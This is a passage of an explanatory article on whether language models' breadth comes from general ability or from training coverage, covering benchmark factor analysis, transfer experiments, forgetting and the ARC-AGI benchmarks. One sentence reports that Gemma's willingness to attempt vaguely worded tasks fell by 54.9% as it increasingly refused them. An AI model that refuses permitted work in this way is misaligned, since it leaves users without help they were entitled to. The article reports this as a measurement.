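The n tests have a total variance of n. The sum of their scores, divided by √n to keep the weights on a standard scale, has a variance of 1 + (n − 1)r, so the share is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

If ten tests are unrelated, the first principal component accounts for 10% of the variance in scores, or one test's worth. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of AI benchmarks. If every pair of the ten tests correlated at 0.73, the first component's share would be (1 + 9 × 0.73) / 10, or about 76%. A large first component is therefore another way of saying that the scores are highly correlated, and it does not explain why they are.

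Stricter versions of factor analysis separate the variance that tests share from the variance specific to each test. Researchers also have to decide how many factors to keep. One common method, parallel analysis, repeats the calculation on random numbers and keeps only the factors larger than those from the random numbers.

### The general factor in language models

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed the scores of 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks. Using parallel analysis, they kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance. Every benchmark's loading on that factor, which is roughly its correlation with the factor, was above 0.76.

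Earlier studies found different numbers of factors. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found one general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in typical studies of people. In the same year, Ryan Burnell and three co-authors studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which the *ADELE technical blog* lists as reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. A later study of 60 models on 44 benchmarks found eight, using a looser rule for how many to keep.

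The choice of tests matters as much as the rule. Ilić and Gignac suspected that using such similar tests had partly inflated their factor. They declined to call it artificial general intelligence because they would expect a general system to show the same pattern on both spatial and verbal tests.

Haznitrama and colleagues describe a test that does not fit the pattern. They adapted three tests that psychologists use on people, including one in which the test-taker works out which piece completes a grid of shapes. Models' scores on the picture version of this test had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks. That figure is very uncertain because the comparison covered at most ten models, but it is a reason to doubt that a factor drawn from mostly text-based benchmarks covers everything a model might be asked to do.

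### Epoch AI's single capability score

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two models often have few tests in common, and old tests become saturated, so a simple average would not work. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which puts models and benchmarks on the same scale:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

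- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty.
- α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability.
- σ is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%.

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If its capability is one unit higher, it should score about 73% when α is 1 and about 88% when α is 2. Ho and colleagues fitted the values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

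The published index uses a different scale, which Epoch AI fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful, and no score corresponds to human-level ability.

Ho and colleagues concede that a single number cannot fully describe a model. Because they assumed one for simplicity, the evidence for a general ability is how well their formula fits the scores, not the existence of the index. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation. This test is generous because the program had already used those scores to choose its values.

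In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounted for about half the variance in the benchmark data. That is less than in Haznitrama and colleagues' study, probably in part because Epoch AI's benchmarks are more varied, including video, games and operating a computer. A second component was only just larger than chance would produce. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models from Anthropic and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so the author named it "Claudiness".

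Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same pattern in later models. Claude models still did better on software engineering than their overall index suggests. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since the math scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were each within one point of their overall index.

### Whether size, date or training data explains the factor

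A general factor can arise without a general ability. Larger models tend to do better on nearly every test, so a sample that mixes large and small models will show high correlations between tests even if each model learned every skill separately.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) tested this objection on 4,395 models and 19 language and reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could predict. By the formula above, that drop would lower the first component's share from about 66% to 51%. Model size therefore explains some of the correlation, but much of it remains.

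Kearns goes further and concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. When Kearns added model size and rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and curved growth, three factors replaced it, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. But rescaling the scores without adding size gave nearly the same result: 41%, 37% and 14%. The rescaling was therefore enough to break up the dominant factor, so this part of the evidence does not show that size created it.

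Developers now rarely publish the size of their best models, so *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses release dates instead. It examines 12 benchmarks. Four of them imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps, including GDPval, which uses tasks from real occupations. Only 96 entries had scores on all 12 benchmarks, and some were the same model at different reasoning settings.

One factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance, and newer models tended to score higher on it. After Zhu adjusted the scores for release date, the factor's share fell to 59.6%. The fall of 14.9 points is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7. It is also hard to interpret, because adjusting for date removes the real progress of newer models along with any coincidence of timing.

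In Zhu's analysis, the four economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. But when Zhu hid each one in turn and predicted it from the other 11 benchmarks, three factors explained 81% of the variation, compared with 77% for a plain average. The plain average did better under other prediction methods, though those methods fitted the data less well. A plain average therefore captures most of the information these tests provide about a model's economic usefulness, but probably not all of it.

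Shared training data could produce the same pattern. Developers draw on much of the same web text and try to improve mathematics, coding and office work with every release. If a developer adds separate training for each of these, all the scores rise together and a general factor appears. Analyzing finished models' scores cannot rule this out.

### How a transfer experiment works

To test for transfer, researchers have to change the training themselves. They start with two copies of the same model, train one on task A, and compare both on task B. Any reliable difference comes from the training on A, since the copies were otherwise identical.

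A copy trained on A may outperform the base model on B only because it has learned to answer in the required format, which practice on almost any task can teach. Training a third copy on an unrelated task helps test for this. If that copy improves on B just as much, the benefit did not come from anything specific to A.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, use a formula that shows what transfer is inside a network. A training step on A changes the error on B by approximately

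−η × (g_A · g_B)

Here g_A lists how much a small increase in each parameter would raise the error on A, g_B does the same for B, and η is the size of the step. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

In a network with two parameters and a step size of 0.01, if g_A is (2, 1) and g_B is (1, 3), the product is 2 + 3 = 5, and a step that helps A also lowers the error on B by 0.05. If g_B is instead (1, −4), the product is 2 − 4 = −2, and the same step raises the error on B by 0.02. If the product is zero, training on A has no immediate effect on B. The formula holds only for small steps, so researchers have to measure the result of a whole training run.

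### Training on mathematics

Researchers often use mathematics for this kind of experiment because programs can check the answers. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first tested more than 20 public reasoning models. Most of the models that were good at mathematics had not improved as much in other domains. The models also differed in size, data and design, so the team ran a controlled experiment.

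It started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a model of 14 billion parameters from Alibaba, and trained copies on mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce correct solutions that a larger model had written. In reinforcement learning, the reward depended only on the final answer. These are the percentage scores:

| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
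|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
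| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning improved mathematics scores by similar amounts, but their effects on other tests were very different. The model trained by reinforcement learning improved on every test in the table, though only very slightly on following instructions. Supervised fine-tuning raised the science and planning scores but lowered the other five scores outside mathematics.

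Some of these changes probably reflect the form of the model's answers more than its ability. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. A score of 2.3% suggests that the model had mostly stopped giving answers in a form the scoring program could read. Both training methods raised a very low planning score to a similar level, which may mean that the model had started giving readable answers on that task.

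Huan and colleagues also summarize transfer in an index, which divides the average percentage gain on other tests by the average percentage gain on mathematics. The index can mislead, and the individual test scores are a better guide. A second fine-tuned model, which learned from solutions without lengthy reasoning, got an index of 741.5 for other kinds of reasoning, compared with 79.6 for reinforcement learning. Its planning score had risen more than sixfold, from 10.7% to 69.3%, while its mathematics had improved only a little. It had become worse at programming and medical questions.

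### Why reinforcement learning usually does less damage

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate text it might never have written itself. Reinforcement learning builds on the model's own attempts, so it usually changes the model less. Huan and colleagues confirmed this by comparing models' internal activity and next-token probabilities before and after training.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found a similar difference inside a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to answer science questions. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities during new training. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the circuits the model already used for other tasks, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

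This advantage does not hold for every model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter Google model, the same training on Huan and colleagues' mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning improved both models' mathematics, but on many other tests one model improved and the other got worse. Qwen may have had more to gain from practice at answering questions of any kind, because Gemma had already learned to follow instructions and Qwen had not.

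Supervised fine-tuning lowered Gemma's scores on every test outside mathematics. Qwen lost less, and it beat the reinforcement-learning models on graduate-level science. This is probably because a larger Qwen model had written the training solutions, which made them easier for Qwen to imitate without changing much.

Cheng and colleagues then compared the methods Qwen used before and after reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts at each of 240 questions. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. For one programming question, Qwen used three methods before the training and a binary search in all 16 attempts after it.

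This suggests how training on mathematics can help with one task and harm another. The training makes the model favor methods that worked on the mathematics problems. Performance on another task improves if those methods also work there, and declines if the task needs a method the model has stopped trying. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that had not appeared in the untrained model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of these methods may be new to the model, but 16 attempts can easily miss a method that the untrained model used only rarely.

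### Training on conversation and other subjects

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that training on mathematics does not improve general reasoning more than training on other things does.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. They trained one copy on 5,000 mathematics problems, with a program checking its answers, and another on 5,000 chat requests, with a second AI model rating its replies. The rating model had learned from human preferences and was never given a correct answer.

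| Test | Before training | Trained on mathematics | Trained on chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME, three years) | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Open-ended conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Chat training improved ordinary mathematics and programming almost as much as mathematics training did, but mathematics training improved conversation much less. Mathematics training was slightly better than chat training only on the hardest competition problems.

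On MATH500, the share of answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to about 20% with either kind of training. Formatting errors had been rare from the start, so better formatting does not explain the gain in mathematics. More plausibly, both kinds of training drew out abilities that the model had partly acquired in pretraining. Most of the improvement in mathematics and programming came within the first 1,000 prompts, which also fits this explanation.

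Huan and colleagues had no copy trained on something unrelated for comparison. Given this result, the better programming scores of their reinforcement-learning model may not be due to mathematics in particular. However, the chat requests covered many subjects, so the copy trained on them may have practiced some of the relevant skills directly.

Yang and colleagues trained copies of a small model, each on 1,000 questions from one of six subjects: mathematics, programming, logic, science, reading tables, and simulation (working out what a process will do). They then tested each copy on all six. Training on tables raised the simulation score by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics raised it by only 5.0. Overall, mathematics was among the subjects that helped the others least.

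Training on a mixture of all six subjects beat training on any single one, whichever subject was tested. Yang and colleagues did better than an even mixture by using a program that repeatedly estimated g_A · g_B for each pair of subjects and chose more questions from those that were currently helping the rest. This gave scores up to 2.8 points higher than a similar program that ignored transfer. Transfer between subjects is therefore large enough to be useful, but it doesn't replace training on many subjects.

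### Training on computer code

Many researchers have suspected that training on code helps language models learn to reason. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) lists the usual reasons: code is logically consistent, it builds complex things from simple parts, and it is less ambiguous than ordinary language. Models trained on code seemed to reason better, but code was usually not the only difference between them and other models.

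Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, isolated the effect of code by training small models from scratch on different mixtures of code and English. In one series, code replaced some of the English, so the total amount of data stayed the same. In the other, they added code to a fixed amount of English, to avoid mistaking the effect of less English for harm from code.

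More code helped with arithmetic and with tasks with structured output, such as turning "A hedgehog ate the cake" into a logical formula. It could harm performance on tasks about grammar, word forms and facts about the world. The models had about 374 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than many current ones, so the balance of benefits and harms may be different today.

*The Magic Correlations* (2026) also found mixed effects. Models with more code in their pretraining did better on some tests of scientific and social reasoning but worse on physical reasoning, perhaps because code rarely describes what happens when objects meet. The paper compared only three proportions of code, from 25% to 45%, and warns that results from small models may not hold for larger ones.

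Training on code therefore seems to help most with tasks that resemble code. This transfer is useful, since it extends to arithmetic and logical formulas, which are not programs, but it is not a general improvement in reasoning.

### When training harms other abilities

Forgetting suggests that a model's abilities are not independent, because training one can damage another. *CapTrack* (2026) measured what models lost when researchers trained them further on instructions. Their ability to perform consistently across languages fell most, by as much as 29.4% in Meta's Llama models. The models' understanding of the text they were given hardly changed.

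The harm also depended on the model. Qwen models stayed fairly stable, while Llama and Gemma models lost some ability in mathematics and programming. A milder method, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, largely preserved factual knowledge and did less damage across languages, about 9%.

Some apparent forgetting is a change in behavior, since a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. In the same study, Gemma's willingness to attempt vaguely worded tasks fell by 54.9% because it increasingly refused them.

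*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gives another example, from models trained to reason in Greek. All 12 versions lost about 3 points on a test of common sense, but a better control showed that the drop was not due to forgetting. Some training methods also made the models leave out the required answer line in 33% to 40% of cases, compared with 12% otherwise. Missing answer lines may also explain why, in Yin and colleagues' experiment, supervised fine-tuning on mathematics lowered a model's score on graduate-level science from 43.4% to 10.1%. Guessing would give 25%, because each question has four options.

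### Protein design and robot control

General-purpose models now do work that has little to do with conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Scientists usually use specialized biology models for this task. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. UA.News, in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026), reports that about 11% of the designs succeeded.

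Specialized models helped GPT-6.2 supply the protein sequences and choose the candidates. An 11% success rate can still be useful, since a laboratory can test many designs and needs only a few that work. But we can't tell whether GPT-6.2 or a specialized model designs proteins better without the specialized model's success rate on the same targets.

Language models can also control a body, at least in simulation. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave several of them a simulated humanoid robot and ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, whereas a program that could handle only language would have had no chance. Astra is still far from reliable, and with a real robot it would also have to cope with worn joints and faulty sensors.

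These results show that one system can do very different kinds of work. They are weaker evidence that ability in language carries over to other domains, because the training data may have covered those domains directly. The web contains biology papers, protein data, robotics manuals and the code of robot simulators, and OpenAI may also have trained its models directly on similar tasks. Learning to control a humanoid without any such material would be remarkable transfer, but people outside the company cannot check whether a model did so.

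### Breadth by transfer and breadth by coverage

Imagine two systems that can do the same thousand tasks equally well. The first has breadth by coverage, because developers trained it on all thousand. The second has breadth by transfer, because developers trained it on only ten and what it learned from those lets it do the other 990.

No test made up of the thousand tasks can distinguish the two systems. Neither can factor analysis, because successive versions of both could improve on everything at once. The difference appears on tasks outside the thousand, which the second system has a good chance of doing, while the first may need new training. The first would also cost more to extend, since its developers would have to collect data for every new task.

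Epoch AI draws a similar contrast between a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and a "contingent" world, in which developers have to work on each ability separately. It treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Developers' heavy spending on training tasks for particular industries is somewhat better evidence, because they would have less reason to buy these tasks if training on a few subjects improved everything else. However, they might still buy them to make faster progress even if transfer were strong.

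*K2-Horizon* trained separate copies of its largest model for different kinds of work and then merged them, which also suggests that broad ability comes from training on each kind of work. As evidence for transfer, language models trained on ordinary web text overtook programs that researchers had designed for single language tasks. But web text contains translations, summaries, and questions with answers, so this success came partly from training on examples of those tasks.

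The controlled experiments cannot settle whether ability carries over between domains in the strongest models. Outside researchers ran most of them on models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters and fairly short training. They also started with models already trained on text about nearly every subject. When training on chat improves such a model's mathematics, the model may be drawing on mathematics from pretraining, which is very different from learning ten tasks and being able to do a thousand.

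A better test would use a task unlike anything in the training data. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark and checking whether the general capability score predicts the results. But outsiders do not know what data the leading models were trained on, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unlike that data. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by using newly invented games. A developer could run a cleaner experiment by removing a whole subject from the training data and testing how well the model learned it afterwards. Outsiders can attempt this only with smaller models whose training data is public.

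The available evidence suggests that current models owe their breadth partly to ability carrying over between subjects, but more to training that covers many subjects directly. Pretraining covers an enormous range, and later practice on one subject can improve others, but the effect is uneven and sometimes negative. Developers can still make a lot of progress by adding tasks to the training, for as long as they can pay for the data and computing power. Someone with a common task, such as writing a contract or fixing a website, may never notice whether a model's ability is general or comes from training on similar tasks. A high average score is weaker evidence that a model can do work that is rare or new.

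## Whether AI can learn tasks unlike those it was trained on

Unfamiliar tasks test generality better than broad exams do, because the model has to work out what to do during the test. Such tasks are hard to provide, because developers who have seen a test's format can train their models on imitations of it.

François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, has made three tests meant to give AI tasks unlike those it was trained on: ARC-AGI-1 in 2019, ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, runs all three. The only prior knowledge the tests require is a basic understanding of objects, shapes, physical forces and agents with goals.

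### Grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The first two benchmarks consist of puzzles on colored grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. As Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) explains, each puzzle typically has two to six examples of an input grid and the output that a hidden rule produces from it. The test-taker must then produce the output for a new input. The rule changes with every puzzle.

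Here is an invented puzzle on a grid with four rows, where row 1 is at the top and all the colored squares are in the same column:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | Red in row 1 | Red in row 4 |
| Example 2 | Red in row 2 | Red in row 4 |
| Example 3 | Blue in row 1, gray in row 4 | Blue in row 3, gray in row 4 |
| Test | Red in row 1, blue in row 2 | ? |

Example 1 fits several rules. The square may fall to the bottom, the whole grid may turn upside down, or every square may move down three rows. In Example 2, turning the grid upside down would put the red square in row 3, and moving it down three rows would push it off the grid, so falling is the best explanation. Example 3 shows that a falling square stops on top of another. The answer to the test is therefore blue in row 4 and red in row 3. None of the examples had two squares falling at once, so the test-taker has to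 apply the rule to a new case.

People find most of these puzzles manageable. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that they take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from ARC-AGI-1 and 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2. Two people who tried ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Ordinary test-takers scored lower in a separate study, where 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on a public set.

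AI took years to score well on ARC-AGI-1 and much less time on ARC-AGI-2. The winner of the first ARC-AGI-1 competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 75.7% in December 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). On ARC-AGI-2, the winning competition entry scored 24% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026.

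One reason to doubt that these scores show a general ability to learn is that the models may have practiced on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning, and can repeat this millions of times. The technical report contains a clue that something like this happened. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly reasoned that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta, although the prompt contained neither the color code nor the name of the test. The model had evidently learned from ARC puzzles, though this does not show that it had seen the private ones.

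The other reason is that narrow systems can do well. Cognizant, an IT company, trained a 75-million-parameter model from scratch on ARC data alone, and it solved about 76% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on a single chip. The model can only do grid puzzles, and it solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2.

### A game from ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicks on a cell. The player is told which controls are available and that the goal is to win, but not what the controls do or what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned.

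In the game cd82, one key rotates a bucket and another dips it in paint. The rotation determines which side gets the new color, and the aim is to reproduce a pattern shown in the top left corner. A sensible player presses each key to see what changes, notices the link between rotation and color, and guesses that the pattern is the target. The player can then plan, rotating the bucket before each dip instead of trying keys at random. Eight of the 11 people who played finished all six levels, and two never got past level 2.

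The designers tried to keep practice on one game from helping much with another. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs. They also published only 25 of the games. The other 110 are harder and rely mostly on different mechanics.

### Scoring by efficiency

A player's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how few actions it needs to finish each level. At launch, the formula for a level was

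score = min(1, h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions in the human baseline, and a is the number the AI system used. If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25%. If it takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. The technical report describes a cutoff at five times the human number, however, so an official run would stop at 50 actions and the system would score zero for the level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15.

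Only moves in the game count as actions. A system can compute for any length of time between moves, so the score measures how much experience of the game it needs, regardless of how much computation it uses.

At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-lowest number of actions among about ten members of the public. ARC Prize changed this in April 2026 because, as its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains, a lucky early choice could produce a baseline that good play alone could not match. The new baseline was the median player's number of actions, and the cap on each level's score rose from 100% to 115% so that a very efficient level could make up for a poor one. Together the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. In September, ARC Prize clarified that the median includes only players who completed the level, which makes it a higher standard than the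 typical player's performance.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states that humans score 100%, meaning that at least two people solved each game. In ARC Prize's data for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) ended in a complete solution. OpenAI estimated from the same kind of records that the average tester would score 48%. A system that scores close to 100% therefore performs well above the average person.

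### Scores from March to November 2026

No leading model scored even 1% at launch, but eight months later one scored 100%. The table draws on the technical report, ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal's (2026) account, in *ARC Prize 2026*, of the foundation's year-end results.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (best at launch) | 0.37% | – |
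| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The harness affects the ranking as well as the scores. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first with the Provider Adapter, while Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first with the standard harness.

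### The dispute over the harness

The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. A model can write notes to itself and carry them forward, but it loses its private reasoning after every action.

OpenAI objected to this in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), pointing out that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh at each move and that the harness deleted the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

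By September, ARC Prize was also testing with such settings, in what it calls the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort. Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. The lowest adapter score came with reasoning effort set to "none". The best adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

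ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that it treats all providers alike and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It has also seen how much a specially built harness can inflate a score. With a harness from researchers at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game but stayed at 0% on another. Such a score partly reflects the skill of the people who built the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* made a similar criticism of Astra's 99.9%.

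OpenAI replies that every test measures a model together with its settings, and that people use its models with the reasoning retained. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compares agents more strictly. It treats any change in what an agent sees or can do as a new environment, and keeps both fixed across comparisons.

The standard score is better for tracking progress since March, because the other models in the table took the test the same way. The adapter score is better for comparing AI with people, who can remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Unlike a harness designed around particular games, OpenAI's settings contain no hints about the games and would help with any long task. Astra's 99.9% is therefore a fair measure of what the whole system can do, but comparing it with Sol's 7.8% exaggerates how much the model itself improved.

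### How the models played

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.43% and 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3. In spring 2026, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of the two models, and its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures.

- **Noticing an effect without seeing its use.** This was the most common. In cd82, Opus knew by its fourth move which key rotated the bucket, and by its sixth it had seen the paint. It never combined the two into a plan for copying the pattern.
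- **Mistaking the game for a familiar one.** GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at bricks, and wasted moves on things that would work only in Breakout.
- **Winning a level for the wrong reason.** In the game ka59, Opus finished level 1 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. Level 2 required pushing and matching shapes. Opus stuck to a version of its theory and never recovered.

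Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 often found the right idea but kept considering others.

The harness probably contributed to these failures, since a model that loses its reasoning after every move will struggle to build up a theory. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games even with its memory intact, and Astra scored eight times as much as Sol when both used the standard harness.

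Astra kept better notes, in a compact notation that it made up as it played. They covered positions, rules and unfinished plans. One note gave the turn number and the player's coordinates, and recorded that the player was carrying nothing and facing west. Another listed, in order, which parts of a mechanism to extend, retract and shorten. Claude Opus 5 had already begun translating games into algebra in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

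In a third harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote its own tools. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these runs as a test of the model and its tools together.

In the Provider Adapter runs, which did not use those tools, Astra at maximum reasoning effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model has understood a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

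People are still much cheaper. Astra's best run on the 55 games used for testing commercial models cost about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### What saturation of ARC-AGI-3 shows

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes ARC-AGI-3 as saturated, and the scores since then support this. Astra learned the rules and goals of dozens of games that it had probably never seen, with less experience than successful human players needed. In March, the ARC-AGI-3 technical report argued that models could automate a domain only if their training covered it well and it provided exact feedback. Astra's result is good evidence against a strict version of that claim, unless its training included many similar games.

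OpenAI may have trained Astra on games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3. It built Astra after the format became public, and a developer could train a model on thousands of imitation games without seeing any private ones. The best evidence on whether such training happens comes from a test of Claude Opus 5. The Decoder reports that Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games, where it improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 identified the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on games of the same genre, though the results can't establish what Anthropic used.

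Systems built for the benchmark have also done well. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that can run offline. The same group won a 2025 trial competition with 12.58%. The competition's private games differ from those used to test commercial models, so its scores are not directly comparable with theirs. But a system does not need broad knowledge of the world to score above 70% in the competition.

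The earlier benchmarks are a further reason for caution. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 in July and 7.8% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. In November, Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% and 2.55%. If solving unfamiliar puzzles required a general ability to learn new things, both models should have done better at unfamiliar games. Lost memory explains only part of the gap between GPT-5.6's two scores. A model that masters the games might likewise fail at the next kind of unfamiliar task.

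Many such tasks differ from the games. The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Each game has a fixed goal and a small set of controls, and nothing changes while the player thinks. A new employee may have to deal with colleagues who change their minds, a goal nobody has defined, and mistakes that are discovered only months later.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalization but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

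### Experience before the test

ARC-AGI-3 measures how much experience a player needs after the game starts. People had not trained for it, and their median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. By this measure, Astra learns faster than people. The comparison would be very different if it included everything a player learned beforehand.

OpenAI has not published the size of Astra's training data, but the largest *K2-Horizon* model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, which gives an idea of the scale. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words by the age of 20. The model's training text is tens of thousands of times larger, and later training may add millions of practice problems.

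Counting words understates the experience people bring to these games. By age 20, people have spent years watching objects fall, collide and disappear behind one another, and many have played hundreds of hours of video games. People may also have evolved to have some of the basic ideas needed for the tests. Researchers have no agreed way to convert this experience into tokens, so nobody can calculate a fair ratio between it and an AI system's training data. Still, people see far less text and far fewer practice puzzles than AI systems do, and they can use their experience to learn many physical and social skills that the games do not test.

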